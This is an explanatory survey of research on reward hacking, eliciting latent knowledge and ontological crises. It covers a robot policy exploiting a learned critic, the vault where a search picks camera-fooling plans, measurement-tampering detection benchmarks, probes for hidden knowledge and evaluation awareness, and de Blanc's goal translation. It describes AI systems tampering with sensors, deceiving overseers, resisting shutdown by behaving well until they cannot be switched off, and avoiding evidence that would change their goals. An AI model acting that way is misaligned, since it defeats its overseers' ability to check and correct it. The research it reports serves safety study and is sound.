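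Stricter scoring can help. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a yes or no answered yes too readily. Counting a run as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false successes in a set of 40 runs that people had checked. But a threshold can't remove false successes that the model is confident about, and those are the ones that training reinforces.

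The most careful study of this effect is by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction, supplied the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer was open. They then tested the trained policies on a real arm. These are the percentages of runs in which the arm succeeded, or failed by opening the upper drawer:

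| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Robometer can barely tell successes from wrong-drawer runs, but a designer would not see this from the success rate or from Robometer's overall accuracy. When a success and a failure are picked at random from the starting policy's runs, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85 per cent of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer run, the figure is 54 per cent, only slightly better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failures are runs in which the arm achieves very little, and these are easy to recognise.

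Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to where it started. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer runs both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and the factor is e to the power of twice the score. If 17 per cent of runs start as successes, 14 per cent as wrong-drawer runs and 69 per cent as other failures, the shares after training are about 27, 23 and 50 per cent. Wrong-drawer runs become more common because they score higher than the other failures, even though they score no higher than successes.

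The team used this explanation to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a second task, where the arm had to stack a particular cube with a decoy beside it. The prediction was correct. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two.

A better model could score the drawer task correctly, because the video shows clearly which drawer is open. It may not help with the robot hand's trick, because the image may not contain the answer when the hand is between the camera and the object. The improvement that Lindner and Tan's team found with larger models is therefore encouraging only for failures like the drawer one.

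Luo and colleagues also found a repair. Before Robometer scores a run, a program redraws the frames with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. The upper drawer then appears not to have moved, so opening it adds nothing to the reward. With this reward, the simulated arm succeeded in 31.3 per cent of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0 per cent, about the same as with the simulator's record. The repair needs no human labels, but it requires the objects' positions, so the reward no longer depends on the camera image alone. It can also hide damage, a drawback that the drawer task doesn't reveal. If the arm knocked over a vase that the instruction didn't mention, the program would redraw the vase upright before scoring, and the reward wouldn't reflect the accident.

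### Rewards from measured signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. They propose replacing human judgements of an agent's behaviour with rewards based on measured results, such as a person's health or a company's profits. Feedback from users would adjust which measurements count.

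*Welcome to the Era of Experience* dates the new era from AlphaProof, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* AlphaProof is a 2024 DeepMind system that learned mathematics by interacting with a program that checks formal proofs. Few other measurements are so close to the goal, because a proof that passes a sound checker is valid. Suppose a user wants to get fitter and the agent's reward is the number of steps recorded by the user's wristband. The agent could increase its reward by encouraging the user to walk, but also by getting someone to strap the wristband to a dog, which would not make the user fitter.

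Silver and Sutton answer that the user would object and the reward would change, perhaps to include heart rate. Critics who work on AI alignment reply that this only moves the agent from one flawed measurement to another. If a capable agent could find a harmful way to maximise every available combination of signals, a good method for choosing among them doesn't help. The user's approval is also a signal that the agent can influence, by persuasion or by hiding what it has done.

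*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, takes a milder view, agreeing that future agents will learn mostly from long streams of interaction and that an adaptable reward may correct a badly chosen objective. But misleading feedback can also push the reward further off course, so it matters whether people can inspect and correct what the agent is learning.

The disagreement is mainly about whether designers could correct a faulty reward in time. They already do this by watching what an agent does and changing the reward, which has worked well for games and simple robots. The critics expect this to fail once an agent can plan around the correction, for example by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. No experiment has settled this. The drawer results show that a measured success rate can rise while a failure spreads unnoticed, but Robometer's scoring stayed fixed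 during training, and Silver and Sutton's rewards would adapt. Limiting rewards to the next hour would give the agent less reason to plan around its users, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope to gain.

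## The diamond in the vault: goals about things the camera cannot settle

Users can correct a faulty reward only if somebody notices the fault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a situation in which nobody watching could notice it. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case. In their thought experiment, a building full of sensors and motors guards a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera but don't know how to work the machinery, so they set up an AI system in four steps:

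1. A neural network, the predictor, receives the video so far and a plan, which is a sequence of actions for the machinery. It learns to predict the rest of the video.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks.
3. Another network learns to predict these judgements.
4. A search tries many plans, and the building carries out the one whose predicted video should get the best judgement.

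People can understand a plan that closes one door, but they can judge a plan with thousands of small actions only by its predicted video. Suppose the best plan that actually protects the diamond shows it on camera in 97 per cent of predicted futures, because a robber occasionally gets past the defences. Another plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, so the camera appears to show the diamond in every predicted future. The search chooses the second plan because it scores higher, even if it is the only such plan among a million.

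Extra cameras would make this harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, but they expect that a good enough search could eventually fool all of them. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

The predictor may have information that the viewers lack. Two plans can lead to the same video, one by leaving the diamond on its pedestal and the other by leaving a fake there. Someone who has only the video cannot distinguish these outcomes. The predictor also receives the plan, so its latent state can differ between them. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering in some way.

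That argument is stronger for the camera than for the diamond. Once a picture covers the lens, the predictor can predict every later frame correctly without tracking the diamond, just as MuZero could play Pong without representing the lamp. If the latent state no longer represents the diamond, no method of questioning can recover its location, although a question about the camera might still reveal that something is wrong.

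### Two ways to answer a question

The owners could add a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues call it the reporter. It reads the predictor's latent state, and people train it on episodes where they are sure of the answer. The reporter could learn to do two quite different things.

A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the latent state. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and converts it into a description people would use, such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

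| Episode | Diamond | Predicted video | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robber fails to get in | there | diamond | there | there | there |
| robber takes the diamond | gone | empty pedestal | gone | gone | gone |
| robber tapes a photograph over the lens in full view, then takes the diamond | gone | a hand, then a photograph | gone | gone | gone |
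| plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake | gone | diamond | there | gone | there |

On the first three kinds of episode, both reporters match every label. Ten thousand more episodes of these kinds would not separate them, even though the third involves a misleading camera. Adding the fourth kind makes training favour the human simulator, because people label those episodes wrongly. If those episodes make up 1 per cent of the training data, the direct translator disagrees with 1 per cent of the labels and the human simulator with none. A search that relies on the simulator's answers will again choose plans that fool people.

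Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete, the model understands the question, and its answer is plainly wrong. They exclude questions such as whether a scratched diamond is still "the diamond". They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce, and they treat the possibility of getting the wrong one as enough reason to look for a better method.

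### Labels from someone who knows the trick

The research works like a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a possible world where that method fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode truthfully.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. A viewer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the example "gone". A reporter that simulates this viewer gets this training example wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

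The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. The reporter's answers match the operator's labels, because the operator can use only tricks that a person could think of. Later the search finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that nobody knows about. The thorough person would see nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is there.

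AI assistants could extend the list by teaching people about transistors. But training a network to predict well may uncover regularities with less effort than people would need to understand them, even with help. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered up to $50,000 for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The center suspected that better data would not be enough and that training would have to depend on how the model works inside.

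The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later idea of this kind, which doesn't require finding a variable for the diamond inside the predictor. Researchers would start with episodes in which the diamond actually stays in the vault and find out why the predictor expects to see it there. In a predictor that models physics, the reason might be that the cameras receive light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. They would then check whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same even though the original atoms have moved, so the explanation fails and the plan is suspect.

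The method requires an exact definition of an explanation and a way of finding one in a large network, and the Alignment Research Center had neither. The Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also considers whether some mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart efficiently. Its example is a probabilistic test for prime numbers. One simple test passes an odd number n if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every odd prime passes, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31. Other tests easily show that 341 is not prime, but a predictor might contain two mechanisms that no efficient test can distinguish. The post accepts that such an example may interest only theorists, so it is more a reason to doubt that the method is guaranteed to work than a reason to expect it to fail in practice.

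### When "the diamond" has no single counterpart

Even a direct translator needs to know which part of the latent state corresponds to the word "diamond". John Wentworth treats this as a general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an agent who chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | a]

where u is the person's utility function and X stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are things the person infers, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. The person cares about their actual values, not about estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

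An AI system meant to help this person has to increase u(X), but X is defined in the person's model. Some variables in X may refer to nothing real, as with a perpetual motion machine. The person may never have estimated others, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never hear about. The system may predict poorly if it adopts the person's model, but the inputs to u may not be defined in a better model of its own.

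Asking people for more judgements doesn't necessarily help. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if their news pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds without such pictures. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news. Ranking actions instead of pictures requires people to foresee the consequences, and a premodern thinker's model of the world may not have included an action such as genetic engineering.

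The diamond can raise the same problem. Suppose the owner wants to keep the stone her grandmother wore, and a thief replaces it with an atom-for-atom copy. A jeweller who wants a stone of that size and cut has lost nothing, but the owner has. A predictor might have one variable for the object's shape, many for its atoms and others for where those atoms came from. Several combinations of these variables would match the owner's use of "the diamond" until the theft and differ only afterwards.

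Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as trees, are less difficult. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so he expects even an alien with a very different model to recognise the pattern. The designer would still have to find the alien's variable for trees and write an objective that refers to it.

### Tampering in small programs

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes testable versions of the vault, written as short Python programs. In each program, a list called a vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. The program then makes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

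In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then removes the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that the diamond is there. The researchers call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are the same but the diamond is still in the list.

Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, 40 per cent are real positives, 10 per cent are fake positives, and another 15 per cent have measurements that disagree. A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the measurements from the code. The researchers then tried to turn it into a detector of fakes without showing it where the diamond was in any untrusted program. They measured how often a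 detector gave a real positive a higher score than a fake one, which would happen half the time by chance.

One of their techniques trains a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, to recognise programs with inconsistent measurements. Such programs often contain tampering that only partly worked. If successful tampering leaves similar traces in the activations, the classifier will detect it too, even without labelled examples.

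The team made three other datasets with the same structure:

| Dataset | What the measurements are supposed to indicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| diamond | the diamond is in the vault | four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| stories | an AI in the story has met its profit target | the classifier for inconsistent measurements did best, but was far from perfect |
| text properties | a passage meets a certain condition | two techniques beat the simple baselines |
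| functions | a program is correct | no technique beat the simple baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how well the diamond techniques worked. In their summary, they say these techniques came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but in their main account of the results, they say none came close. The failure on functions is easier to understand, because the models there predicted individual measurements much less well. They scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for the diamond programs. A model that can't predict whether a test will pass may contain no hidden information about whether the function is correct.

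In a post with the same title as the paper, Redwood Research, where the team worked, calls tampering its best guess at the most important and tractable kind of latent-knowledge problem. Failed tampering can leave evidence, as in the programs with inconsistent measurements, while many other questions about a model's knowledge have no such evidence. But the datasets were fixed in advance, and nothing in them was trying to avoid detection. A search that rejects plans the detector flags would be a much harder test, because it would favour whatever tampering the detector misses.

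### Reading answers from activations

Another approach looks for the correct answer in a model that has learned to give a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In one set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 78", the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob.

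The researchers then trained linear probes, which predict the correct answer from a weighted sum of a model's activations. In the hardest test, a probe trained on Alice's easy questions had to find the correct answers to difficult questions in Bob's prompts. On a truthfulness measure where 0.5 is chance, a probe trained on Bob's own answers scored an average of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between these scores, for a score of about 0.79. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent.

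These results are relevant to the choice between reporters. For Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so the training examples don't determine which of them a probe learns to find. In the middle layers of the network, the probes mostly found the correct answer. But success varied a lot between subjects, and the best method recovered only 40 per cent of the gap on science questions. An unsupervised method, which looks for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation consistently, recovered 15 per cent on average when trained on all the examples.

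Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They described the normal pattern of probe outputs using only Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new examples were from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. But every untruthful case contained the name Bob, and tampering in a vault may have no such marker. The models also learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice in the same training that gave them Bob's mistakes, so they probably had a representation of the truth that a probe could find.

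Later work has tried to say exactly what counts as latent knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) lets h(x, y) be the vector of activations for question x with answer y. A model has latent knowledge of the correct answer y\* if, at some layer, there is a linear function φ such that

φ(h(x, y\*)) > φ(h(x, y)) for every wrong answer y

This requirement is easy to meet for a single question. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for the correct answer and (0, 1) for the only wrong one. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 and −1, so a suitable function exists. Subtracting the first from the second favours the wrong answer equally well. The test is informative only if one function works for many questions that weren't used to choose it. It also requires knowing y\*, which is what the diamond's owners are trying to find out.

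The other recent results are mixed. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) used questions with a hidden intermediate step. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so a model must first identify Sally Ride. The researchers recorded the model's activations for her name in plain text, subtracted those for random words, and looked for the same pattern while the model reasoned in an encoded form. In the intermediate layers, encoded and ordinary text had similar representations. This is good evidence that a model's representation of a concept can remain similar when the model writes in a different form, but the researchers had to know which concept to look for.

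An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, without a separate probe for each concept. This makes it close to the reporter in the vault. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), earlier work showed that such oracles can recover information that the other model acquired in training and that was absent from its input text. But further training on activations of this kind can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts instead of improving its ability to detect them. More training on the subject of interest is therefore not a safe way to improve a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a reporter inside the model itself, a second persona with access to the same activations.

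Some knowledge is harder to find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model can recognise a test without saying so. It used probes to predict from the activations whether the model would go on to produce a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median score of 0.661 over four benchmarks and was compatible with chance on two of them. Four directions obtained by contrasting examples had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56. One of these directions scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have made it seem to work very well.

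Experiments without probes also show a gap between what affects a model and what it reports. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were writing them. Every model assigned a lower probability to the text after the change, but almost none reported that someone had interfered. When a model mentioned the oddity, it explained it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. These are the usual explanations for odd words in human writing, so the replies look more like the human simulator's answers than the direct translator's. However, the drop in probability shows only that the words were unexpected, and a model may detect that without representing the cause.

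### Would the predictor think in terms of diamonds?

The optimistic view is that a good predictor will have a concept of the diamond that people can find. Video is easier to predict when the objects in it keep their shape and move continuously. A tiny flaw in the real diamond would appear in frame after frame, so its absence from later frames would be evidence that they show something else. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, even very different predictors would use such regularities. The successes with quirky models and encoded text fit this view, since simple methods found the answer or the concept in a form that carried over to new situations.

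But these were language models, which learn from human writing and can hardly predict it without human categories. The researchers also chose questions about sums, places and famous people, for which they already had the words and the answers. The results therefore support looking for human concepts in language models, but they are weak evidence about a predictor that learned only from sensor readings, or one that has discovered regularities nobody has named.

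Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor whose concepts are messy, neither finer nor coarser than ours, than about one that uses neat but unfamiliar physics. They think some of the computation inside language models already looks messy in this way, and that it could become harder to understand as models surpass human abilities. Neither the probes nor the tampering datasets test that possibility, because researchers chose the target in advance.

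Even if a model has human-like concepts, that doesn't determine which reporter training will produce, either. "What a person watching this would believe" is also a human concept, and a model that learns from human writing gets a lot of practice predicting what people will say. The better the model represents people, the easier it may be for the reporter to simulate a viewer. Finding a concept in the activations is useful only if the reporter's answers depend on that concept when people would be fooled.

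Two concepts can also match for a long time and then diverge. Suppose one person tracks a parcel by watching the van and another by checking the courier's website. They report the same location every day until someone enters a false delivery on the website. Similarly, a predictor's nearest equivalent of "the diamond is in the vault" might depend on the vault's own records, which usually match the diamond's location.

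The Alignment Research Center has suggested tests in which the gap between human concepts and the model's description is larger. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors stand 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. Researchers would then try to distinguish these cases from ones in which two different gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart.

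The rules are defined only in terms of cells, so a network could predict the sensors without treating a glider as an object. The Alignment Research Center expects that ordinary training on labelled examples would solve this particular puzzle, because simulating a human viewer has no obvious advantage. It would be more informative to solve it by checking whether the sensors fired for the usual reason, since that method does not require the network to have a concept of a glider.

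## A corridor that turns out longer: goals when the description changes

A network that predicts the Game of Life one cell at a time may have no concept of a glider, in which case nobody can give it a goal about gliders. An agent can also start with the concepts its goal requires and lose them later, when it adopts a better model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology (the states and entities in its model) has changed. A goal defined as a function of the old states is undefined for the new ones, so the agent can't plan until it has restated the goal in terms of the new states.

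His first example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The designer can write this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms. The utility function still takes a list of moving atoms as its input, but the new model doesn't provide one.

A change of ontology is harmless if the new description only divides the old cells more finely, because each new state lies inside one old cell and can take that cell's value. Assigning a value becomes difficult when a new state overlaps two old cells or matches none. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that connecting goals to a changed ontology is many problems of varying difficulty, and that changes in granularity are only one broad category.

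### Four positions become five

De Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. As in a POMDP, each model has a matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x and a single matrix A of observation probabilities for the sensor readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

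The method is to find a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U lists the values of the old states, Uφ lists the values of the new ones, each an average of the old values weighted by those probabilities. A second map goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

A good pair of maps lets each model predict the other. To test this, the agent translates a new state into old ones, applies an action in the old model, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the sensor readings. The method chooses the two maps that minimise:

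Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q) for a true distribution p and an approximation q, added up over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when p and q are equal, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size. The version here follows its explanation in words.)

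De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. The best gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new corridor's ends match the old ones. Positions 2 and 4 match the two old positions between the ends, and the middle position is split almost equally between those two old positions.

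The fit is far from perfect. When the agent moves right from the middle, new position 3, it always reaches position 4 in the new model. In the old model, it starts at old position 2 or 3 and moves to old position 3 or 4, reaching old position 3 with a probability of 0.503. The return map sends old position 4 to new position 5, and old position 3 to new position 4 with a probability of 0.715. The chance of arriving at new position 4 is therefore 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, which gives a penalty of about 1.5 bits. The return map also sends old position 3 to new position 3 with a probability of 0.283. If it didn't, a move from new position 2 to new position 3 would be impossible under the old model, and the penalty would be infinite.

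De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other description and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends of the corridor, but the middle position returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, less than its chance of coming back as either neighbour. Some loss is unavoidable, because five new states can't all stay distinct when translated into four old ones.

### One step from the right end

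Any goal over the old positions can now be translated by multiplication:

| Goal in the old model | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| stand one step left of the right end | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| stand as far right as possible | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2.49, 3, 4 |

The first result is the one de Blanc wanted. It is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The third result is also sensible.

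The second goal gives the middle position a value of 0.496, about half that of position 4. The value is about half because the middle position has no single counterpart in the old description. It doesn't represent doubt about location, since the agent knows exactly where it is when it stands in the middle. The exact digits mean little, because the mirror image of this solution fits equally well and would give 0.503.

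If the agent can walk freely, it will go to position 4, and the difference between the goals won't show in its behaviour. But suppose it is in the middle and can move only by a faulty trolley, which takes it to position 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise strands it at the left end. The ride is worth 0.4 and staying is worth 0.496, so the agent stays. If only the square next to the right end counted, staying would be worth nothing and the agent should take the ride.

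The right translation also depends on why the designer chose position 3. In the old corridor, that position was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, so either goal gives the same list, 0, 0, 1, 0. In the longer corridor these are different places. If the designer chose position 3 because of an electrical socket two steps from the left end, the right translation is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and de Blanc's method sends the agent past the socket. A better search for φ can't fix this, because the old utility function doesn't include the reason for the choice.

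A goal defined on the agent's history would have distinguished the two positions. "I saw the right end and have moved left once since" picks out new position 4, while "I saw the left end and have moved right twice since" picks out the middle. De Blanc considers defining goals on percepts (sensor inputs), since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the ontology changes. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designer wants. In the corridor, a picture of an end wall could fool the agent, as blue paint fooled the camera. New sensors would also leave such a goal undefined.

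Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, takes an intermediate approach. The reward is not a function of the observation history, and the agent can't perceive it, but the agent can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, which may be costly. The post cites de Blanc's translation problem and avoids it by considering only a restricted class of reward functions.

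### What the method can't do

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models, and the computation is intractable for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to other researchers. He imagines a programmer writing the goal for one understandable ontology, then using the method to translate it to a family of other ontologies before anyone switches the agent on.

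In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one early reader of de Blanc's paper thought that changes of ontology involve so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was premature. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap p and q. That asymmetry matters less here because the formula includes both directions of translation, so exchanging the old and new models leaves the total the same.

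A more serious limit is that averaging can't make any new state worth more than the best old one. Suppose an agent values each diamond at 1 and its old model allowed for at most 100 diamonds. If it discovers that the world has room for a million, this kind of translation can't value any state above 100, so the agent may have no reason to make more than 100 diamonds.

### Diamonds without carbon atoms

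The best-known version of the problem is about diamonds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because physics seems to define it exactly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Even this goal has two difficulties. The designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and therefore what a carbon atom is. They may also not know how the agent's model represents diamonds, which was the problem with the predictor in the vault.

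One reply is to fix the ontology in advance and make the agent explain every new fact within it. Arbital tests this with AIXI-atomic, an imaginary version of AIXI whose programmers know only the physics of about 1900. AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects, so the function always has a value.

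The agent then observes the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of classical atoms would produce directly. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. In the agent's model, what we call a diamond is only part of the simulation, so the agent tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

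A fixed ontology can do less damage in the corridor than with diamonds, because the discovery about diamonds concerns the objects that the goal counts. An agent that can represent only four positions would expect to cross the corridor in three moves, but it always needs four. It could explain the extra move by supposing that a quarter of its moves fail. That gives the right average, but the chance of needing exactly four moves would be only 0.32, and the chance of needing exactly four on ten crossings in a row would be about one in 100,000. The agent predicts badly, but it can still reach the right end by moving right until it sees the wall.

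Intuitively, the agent should adopt the new physics and reinterpret "carbon atom" as a six-proton nucleus and its electrons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. One of its suggestions is a program that searches each new model for something that fits a description. To find carbon, for example, the program would look for six small things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, bonded to four similar things.

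If these are electrons, protons and neutrons, the description fits carbon-12 but not carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1 per cent of natural carbon. An atom would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, so the program would ignore about 5 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond. The old goal did not specify whether carbon-13 counted, but this description excludes it. Arbital makes a similar point about carbon-14, and compares it with deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. People may agree on all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee.

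The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but finding them raises the same problem if its goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms. A commenter objects that an agent would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions rather than from a description in terms of atoms, and could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. He thinks the diamond example makes the problem look strange because it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end.

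This is a good objection to the worry about finding the programmers. It helps less with carbon-13, because examples the agent learned from before it knew about neutrons don't show whether neutrons matter. Arbital describes the problem as one that designers are more likely to avoid in practice, if people can check changes to the agent's representation as fast as they occur. The problem is also likely, according to Arbital, to arise well before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent would represent an aeroplane's wings in one way and its atoms in another, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about them.

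### Alice and the fourth dimension

Another reply makes the goal conditional on the ontology. Suppose Alice's utility function assigns a value to every arrangement of a three-dimensional world, and she learns that space has a fourth dimension. Her function is undefined for four-dimensional states. She might conclude that the world has infinite value because it contains infinitely many three-dimensional layers, but that would follow only if the value of the whole were the sum of the values of its layers, a rule her utility function doesn't include.

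A simplified world with three layers, worth 10, 4 and 1 to her, shows how much depends on the rule she adds. She can also create a fourth layer worth 2:

| Rule | Three layers | Four layers | Should she add the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| add the layers | 15 | 17 | yes |
| take their average | 5 | 4.25 | no |
| count only her own layer, worth 10 | 10 | 10 | makes no difference |

In a world with one layer, all three rules lead to the same choices, so we can't tell from Alice's past choices which one she held. De Blanc's method would produce an average of some kind, because it always does.

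If Alice's values are explicitly conditional on there being three dimensions, she won't apply them where they don't fit. She will notice the problem and think about what to value next, which is better than carrying on with a meaningless calculation. But the condition only determines when she stops using the old goal. Somebody still has to supply the new one, and a designer can write "if there are four dimensions, use this instead" only for discoveries they anticipate.

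The condition also needs careful wording. If the goal changes when the agent *believes* in a fourth dimension, an agent that likes its present projects has a reason to cancel the experiment that would convince it. Cancelling the experiment wouldn't change which goal is right if the goal depended instead on how many dimensions there actually are.

### How people cope

People have been through many changes of this kind and kept acting. They once thought of themselves as separate from the physical world, then learned that they were made of atoms, and they carried on with ordinary activities such as eating. This is some evidence that a mind can keep functioning when its ontology changes.

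It is weaker evidence that goals survive. LessWrong's *ontological crisis*, a short encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that depended on God may stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences. They may end up content, but they judge the result by their new values, whereas a designer wants to know whether the agent still pursues the *old* goal. The entry warns that a change in an AI's goals could go unnoticed until something goes wrong, just as the value of 0.496 would go unnoticed until the trolley arrived.

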